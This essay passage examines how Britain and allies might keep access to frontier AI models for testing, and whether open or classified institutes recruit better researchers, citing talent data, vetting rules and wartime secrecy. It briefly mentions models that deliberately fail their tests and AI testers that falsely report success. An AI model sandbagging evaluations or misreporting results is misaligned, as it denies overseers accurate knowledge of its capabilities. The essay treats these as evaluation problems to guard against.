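RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require companies to provide access. Britain has no such power, though one peer in the Lords wanted to let AISI delay or prevent a dangerous launch. Such laws are useful against a reluctant company that wants to sell in Europe or Britain, but much less useful against an American export order. The company would have to break one law to obey the other, and it would probably obey its home government.

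A more ambitious answer is for allies to build their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and others, proposes that countries outside the two AI superpowers do this together. In Britain, RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK intends to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister preferred to invest in parts of the supply chain that other countries can't do without, and pointed to £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £500 million for British AI firms.

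A model that costs millions is unlikely to match one that costs billions, and a shared programme would probably still need American-designed chips, which are also subject to US export law. An allied model would help defenders most, because a utility looking for flaws in its own software can use any model that is good enough. It would help evaluators less, because AISI could not learn what Mythos 5.1 can do by testing a British model, however good that model became.

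Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some of the same independence for less money. No government can switch off a copy that a researcher already has. RUSI says that some open models are approaching the frontier in cyber tests, though closed models are still better at the hardest parts of exploiting flaws. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Tarassenko warned against relying on them. That objection is weaker for research, because a team can run a Chinese model on an isolated computer inside the invented grid and learn a good deal about what such models can do.

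The remaining option is to keep a copy of an American model on allied soil, much as Belfield's partnership would send weights to a licensed body in each member country. If AISI had Mythos 5 in its own secure data centre, Anthropic could not cut it off by blocking foreign users. But a copy would be harder to get than ordinary access. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so the American government would have a much stronger legal claim to control the transfer. Anthropic would also worry about theft. The June letter covered transfers within a foreign country too, so under a similar order AISI might need American permission to share its copy with a university in its own country. The copy would also become outdated quickly, since having Mythos 5 would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

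## Whether openness brings in more talent

Supporters of unclassified institutions argue that many of the best AI researchers are foreigners who can't or won't work in secret, so an open institution can hire better people and do better research. This is right only if classification keeps those researchers out, open institutions hire them, and the research improves as a result.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

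The most useful count comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in 2020 by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. It covers a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, which accepts about one paper in five, and records where they had studied and where they worked. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 59 per cent of them worked at American institutions, compared with 11 per cent in China and 10 per cent in Europe. But only 31 per cent of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, while 27 per cent had taken it in China, 11 per cent in India and 11 per cent in Europe.

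The remaining 20 per cent came from everywhere else, including allies such as Canada and Japan but also countries such as Iran. So between 11 and 31 per cent of top researchers at American institutions had probably studied in an allied country first. The Chinese group alone is about as large as the upper figure, and an institution open only to allies would exclude the researchers in that group who are still Chinese citizens.

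A first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality. Someone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford in 2005 may well be an American citizen by now, and so able to apply for a clearance. According to *Voices of Innovation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes planned to seek permanent residency or citizenship. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more skilled immigration, told the White House in 2025 that most people with AI doctorates in the United States were foreign-born. That is probably right, but clearance rules exclude foreign citizens, who must be considerably fewer than the foreign-born.

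When the Paulson Institute repeated its count with authors from the 2022 conference, the American share of top researchers had fallen to 42 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 per cent. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) adds that South Korea, Europe and the United Kingdom were also becoming more attractive places to work. An allied institute outside the United States might therefore find it easier to recruit than in 2019. However, both counts are getting old, and they miss people at the leading AI companies who no longer publish much.

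Most of the Chinese researchers who had already moved to America stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, and found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that among contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. This figure can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers leave America, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's research papers will mostly contain people who chose to work in China.

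### Who could get a clearance, and who would want one

American clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, and some jobs require applicants to have one already. CAISI advertised for a specialist in offensive cyber techniques with a current Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence. It was hiring under a special authority for occupations in which its parent agency, NIST, has a severe shortage of candidates. The clearance requirement would rule out almost every foreigner, as well as an American professor who had never worked for the government.

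In hiring, Britain's AISI relies more on where people have lived than on their nationality. It can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers*. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status. For some jobs, staff need one of the two lower levels of vetting, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years.

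The institute's rules vary by team. Everyone on the chemical and biological team needs Developed Vetting, but AISI's *Expression of Interest* for that team requires UK residence for five of the last ten years, not ten. For the cyber team, the institute's *Expression of Interest* requires a basic check and states a strong preference for people eligible for the lowest level of national security vetting. A Japanese cyber specialist who had just moved to London could therefore start work, though her lack of UK residence might count against her. A Japanese biologist who had also just moved there would have to wait about five years.

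Good survey evidence on how many researchers would be willing to work in secret is hard to find, so any figure is mostly a guess. Some might refuse because they would have to answer intrusive questions about their private lives, or because several years of unpublished work would make it difficult to get a university job later. Others might accept because a classified project could offer the most important problems and data that nobody else has.

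### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 1,000 qualified AI researchers work in the United States and a government wants to hire some of them for a classified project. The shares below are assumptions, though the nationality shares are loosely based on the counts above.

1. 450 of the researchers are American citizens. About 310 of these studied in the United States, and the rest came from abroad and became citizens.
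2. 40 per cent of the citizens are willing to go through vetting and work in secret, which leaves 180.
3. 80 per cent of those get a clearance, which leaves 144.

Suppose another 150 of the 1,000 are citizens of allied countries. If their own governments could clear them at the same rates, and the United States accepted those clearances, the total would rise by 48 people to 192.

An unclassified institution would have more researchers to choose from. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers would work there and 90 per cent of those would pass its lighter checks. It could then choose from 324 people (243 Americans and 81 allied nationals), more than twice the 144 cleared Americans.

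More than half of the extra people are Americans. Dropping the secrecy adds 99 American citizens who would have refused or failed vetting, while admitting allies adds 81 people. So the case for openness may depend at least as much on Americans who dislike secrecy as on foreigners whom the law excludes. The institution would also gain 216 of the other 400 researchers, who are citizens of neither the United States nor an ally, if it could admit them. An institution that admits only allies would therefore miss most of the foreign talent that supporters of openness cite.

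The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other two at their original values.

| Assumption | Original value | Range | Cleared Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are US citizens | 45% | 31% to 60% | 99 to 192 |
| Share of citizens willing to be vetted and work in secret | 40% | 20% to 70% | 72 to 252 |
| Share of willing citizens who get a clearance | 80% | 60% to 95% | 108 to 171 |

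Willingness to work in secret matters most, mainly because we know so little about it. If 60 per cent of citizens would do so, the same share as would work in the open, the classified project could choose from 216 Americans. The open institution's pool would then be one and a half times as large. If 20 per cent would work in secret, the open pool would be four and a half times as large. A government could narrow this range fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred researchers what they would accept.

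A project that needs thirty people could fill its posts from any of these pools, so the size of the pool matters only if the best few researchers are much better than the rest. If skill is unrelated to nationality or willingness, the classified project's pool would include, on average, one or two of the ten best researchers overall, and the open institution's about three. That difference could be important for a difficult problem such as detecting a model that deliberately fails its tests, but would matter much less for running a standard test on each new model.

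### Whether unclassified institutions hire foreigners

AISI is the clearest example of a government institute that can recruit widely while studying sensitive questions. It can sponsor visas, and its staff have opportunities to publish. IARPA also reached researchers in a dozen countries through unclassified contracts. But AISI's hiring rules don't show how many foreigners it has hired, or whether those it hired would have refused a classified job.

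Even unclassified research jobs at American institutions can be closed to foreigners. CAISI has advertised for a research scientist to evaluate AI systems in real settings and publish the results, with no mention of a clearance, but most American civil service jobs are open only to citizens. NIST invited US citizens to apply for an associate researcher post in its AI technology group, even though its associates aren't federal employees. A recruitment site labels NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* post "U.S. Citizen Only", though the label may not come from NIST.

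CAISI also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which might suit a visitor from an allied institute better than a civil service job. Early in 2026, though, NIST managers were telling researchers about a new three-year limit that would affect noncitizens in visiting positions and count time they had already spent there, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). NIST would review people from China, Russia and other "high-risk" countries first, and finish by the end of the year with those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other four members of the Five Eyes. NIST scientists understood that the limit would apply even to permanent residents.

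None of the scientists had seen the policy in writing, and nearly all spoke anonymously. On 6 March NIST's acting director told staff by email that there was no ban on foreign associates from any country and no fixed limit on their stay. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), some foreigners were leaving anyway. The two reports were mostly about physicists, so CAISI's visitors may not have been affected. But NIST's physics research isn't secret either, and its foreign researchers still couldn't be sure of finishing a doctorate there.

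The White House's science strategy of August 2026 aims to attract foreign talent. Nextgov points out that the previous year's National Security Strategy had claimed that global talent "undercuts American workers". A researcher deciding where to spend the next five years has to allow for another change in policy. Unclassified institutions can recruit foreigners, but only if a government admits them and they believe it will let them stay.

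### Whether the research improves

The First World War and the boycott of scientists from the defeated Central Powers severely interrupted international scientific cooperation. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that scientists began to cite recent research from abroad less often, and that the titles of papers from different countries became less similar.

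One study compared two groups of scientists before and after 1914. The first had relied on leading research from abroad, and the second on leading research from home. The war disrupted everyone's work, but only the first group lost its main source of new ideas, so a difference between the groups is a reasonable measure of the effect of that loss. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. It also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

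Access to the very best work mattered most. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most prolific scientists' productivity fell most in absolute terms. This somewhat supports the idea that losing a few exceptional people is worse than losing many good ones, though Iaria and colleagues studied access to research, not who joined a team.

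A cleared AI team can still read every published paper and download every open model, so classification doesn't cut it off from foreign research the way the First World War cut off scientists. Those scientists are more like the allied researchers who can't read the cleared team's results. The postwar boycott also separated former enemies, while a classified project among allies would keep some of its members in close contact.

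The Second World War provides more direct evidence about secrecy. The US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted the orders all at once when the war ended. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the affected companies shifted their patenting away from the kinds of technology the orders had covered, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. The secrecy also restricted commercial use of the inventions and held back later work based on them.

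But Gross concludes that the policy appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. The study therefore suggests that secrecy can protect a dangerous AI finding but can also discourage people from working in a field long after the danger has passed.

Gross's result is hard to apply to AI research today. A company that files fewer patents in a field may still be inventing things and protecting them in another way, as AI companies often do with their training methods. Inventors also received the orders after they had made a discovery, whereas people who join a classified AI project know the conditions beforehand. Neither study measured what happens when a research team hires more foreigners or stops requiring clearances. Together they make it plausible that openness improves AI research, but they don't show by how much, or whether the improvement would come from the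 people an institute hires or from everyone else being able to read its work.

### Erdal Arıkan and Qian Xuesen

People who worry about losing foreign talent often mention Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who trained in the United States and later invented polar codes, which correct errors in data sent over a noisy channel and are used in 5G mobile networks. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026) argues that Arıkan returned to Turkey because the American government didn't support long-term research in theoretical mathematics. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, approached him some years later, took up his work and became the world's leading supplier of wireless equipment. Donovan, who used to handle research security at the White House, thinks that funding Arıkan would have cost taxpayers less than the later campaign against Huawei.

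The case is weak evidence about classification because, as Donovan acknowledges, nobody excluded Arıkan for security reasons. It is also awkward for supporters of openness, because Huawei's engineers could read his paper on polar codes like anyone else. Arıkan published it in 2009, more than twenty years after he had gone home, and we don't know whether he would have made the same discovery in America. Polar codes alone can't explain much of Huawei's success, since 5G networks use them for control signals and a different type of code for the data. The case shows that a country can lose a scientist and see a rival benefit from his work, but not how often this happens or that a different secrecy policy would have prevented it.

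Donovan's other example is closer to the argument. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because officials feared that he supported the Chinese Communist Party. He went on to build China's missile and space programmes, so a security decision did push out an exceptional scientist and greatly help a rival. But an allied researcher who can't join an American project will most likely work in her own country. That is a real loss for the project, but it doesn't give her skills to an adversary.

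### Pay, computing and small teams

Low pay may keep more good researchers out of government than secrecy does. AISI offers between £65,000 and £145,000 for its chemical and biological team, which is generous for the British civil service but far less than a leading AI company would pay an experienced researcher. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a job in 2026 that required eligibility for Developed Vetting and paid between £45,505 and £51,465. Someone with an offer from an AI company might turn that job down because of the pay alone.

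Low pay affects open institutions too, so it would shrink both pools in the calculation without necessarily changing the ratio between them. But a government shouldn't expect good applicants just because it has removed the clearance requirement. AISI tries to make up for its pay by offering access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. A classified employer could match the model access and computing power, but it would struggle to match the opportunities to publish.

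Security also takes money that could go to pay and computing. Donovan quotes an estimate by JASON, based partly on costs at the University of Oklahoma, that secure buildings and compliance staff might add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme that already cost about that much, roughly doubling its cost. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a project that spent hundreds of millions on computing, so the estimate is most relevant to the universities and small institutes that allies might join.

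A more serious objection is that secret teams have done outstanding work. Three people at GCHQ discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption before anyone outside the agency did, and the wartime atomic bomb project succeeded under very strict security. If the right few people are willing to join, a government may not need a large pool of candidates.

The Manhattan Project relied on foreign scientists, so it is a poor argument for a citizens-only rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. Officials decided they needed these people and found a way to admit them. IFP has proposed something similar for AI, a recruitment programme modelled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists into American government research after the Second World War. A classified project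 can therefore include foreign talent if the government wants it enough to make exceptions, but officials are more likely to make them for a famous physicist than for a promising 25-year-old.

Secrecy rules also stopped the bomb project's cleared staff from helping one another, even though the project already had the right people. Donovan retells Richard Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium for the bomb. The staff there didn't know enough nuclear physics to solve their production problems, and risked a major accident, because the scientists who understood the physics were at Los Alamos. Production recovered after Feynman and others persuaded the government to share what the staff needed to know. An AI project that separated its model testers from its power-grid specialists could make the same mistake.

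### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some AI research, including a good deal of the programming. This weakens the argument that a government needs a large pool of people. If each researcher can direct several AI agents, ten cleared people might be able to build and run tests that once needed fifty. An open institution would get the same help, so it might keep its advantage in numbers, but the classified team could still be large enough for the work.

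AI helps less with deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. In the grid example, an agent could generate hundreds of simulated networks overnight, but someone would still have to notice that they all had the same unrealistic weakness. Using one model to test another adds another problem, because both might miss the same flaws or the tester might report a success that didn't happen. People who can catch such mistakes are probably scarce, and they become more valuable as the routine work gets easier. The argument for openness then depends less on hiring many foreigners and more on reaching a few exceptional ones, along with outsiders who can check the work.

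Automation also makes researchers more dependent on the models they use. A classified team would need a capable model that runs inside its secure building, with enough computing power for many agents. The allied members of an open team could lose access to their models under another order like the one in June 2026, which cut off even Anthropic's own foreign staff. A British researcher who relied on AI agents would then lose the agents that did much of her team's work, as well as a model to study.
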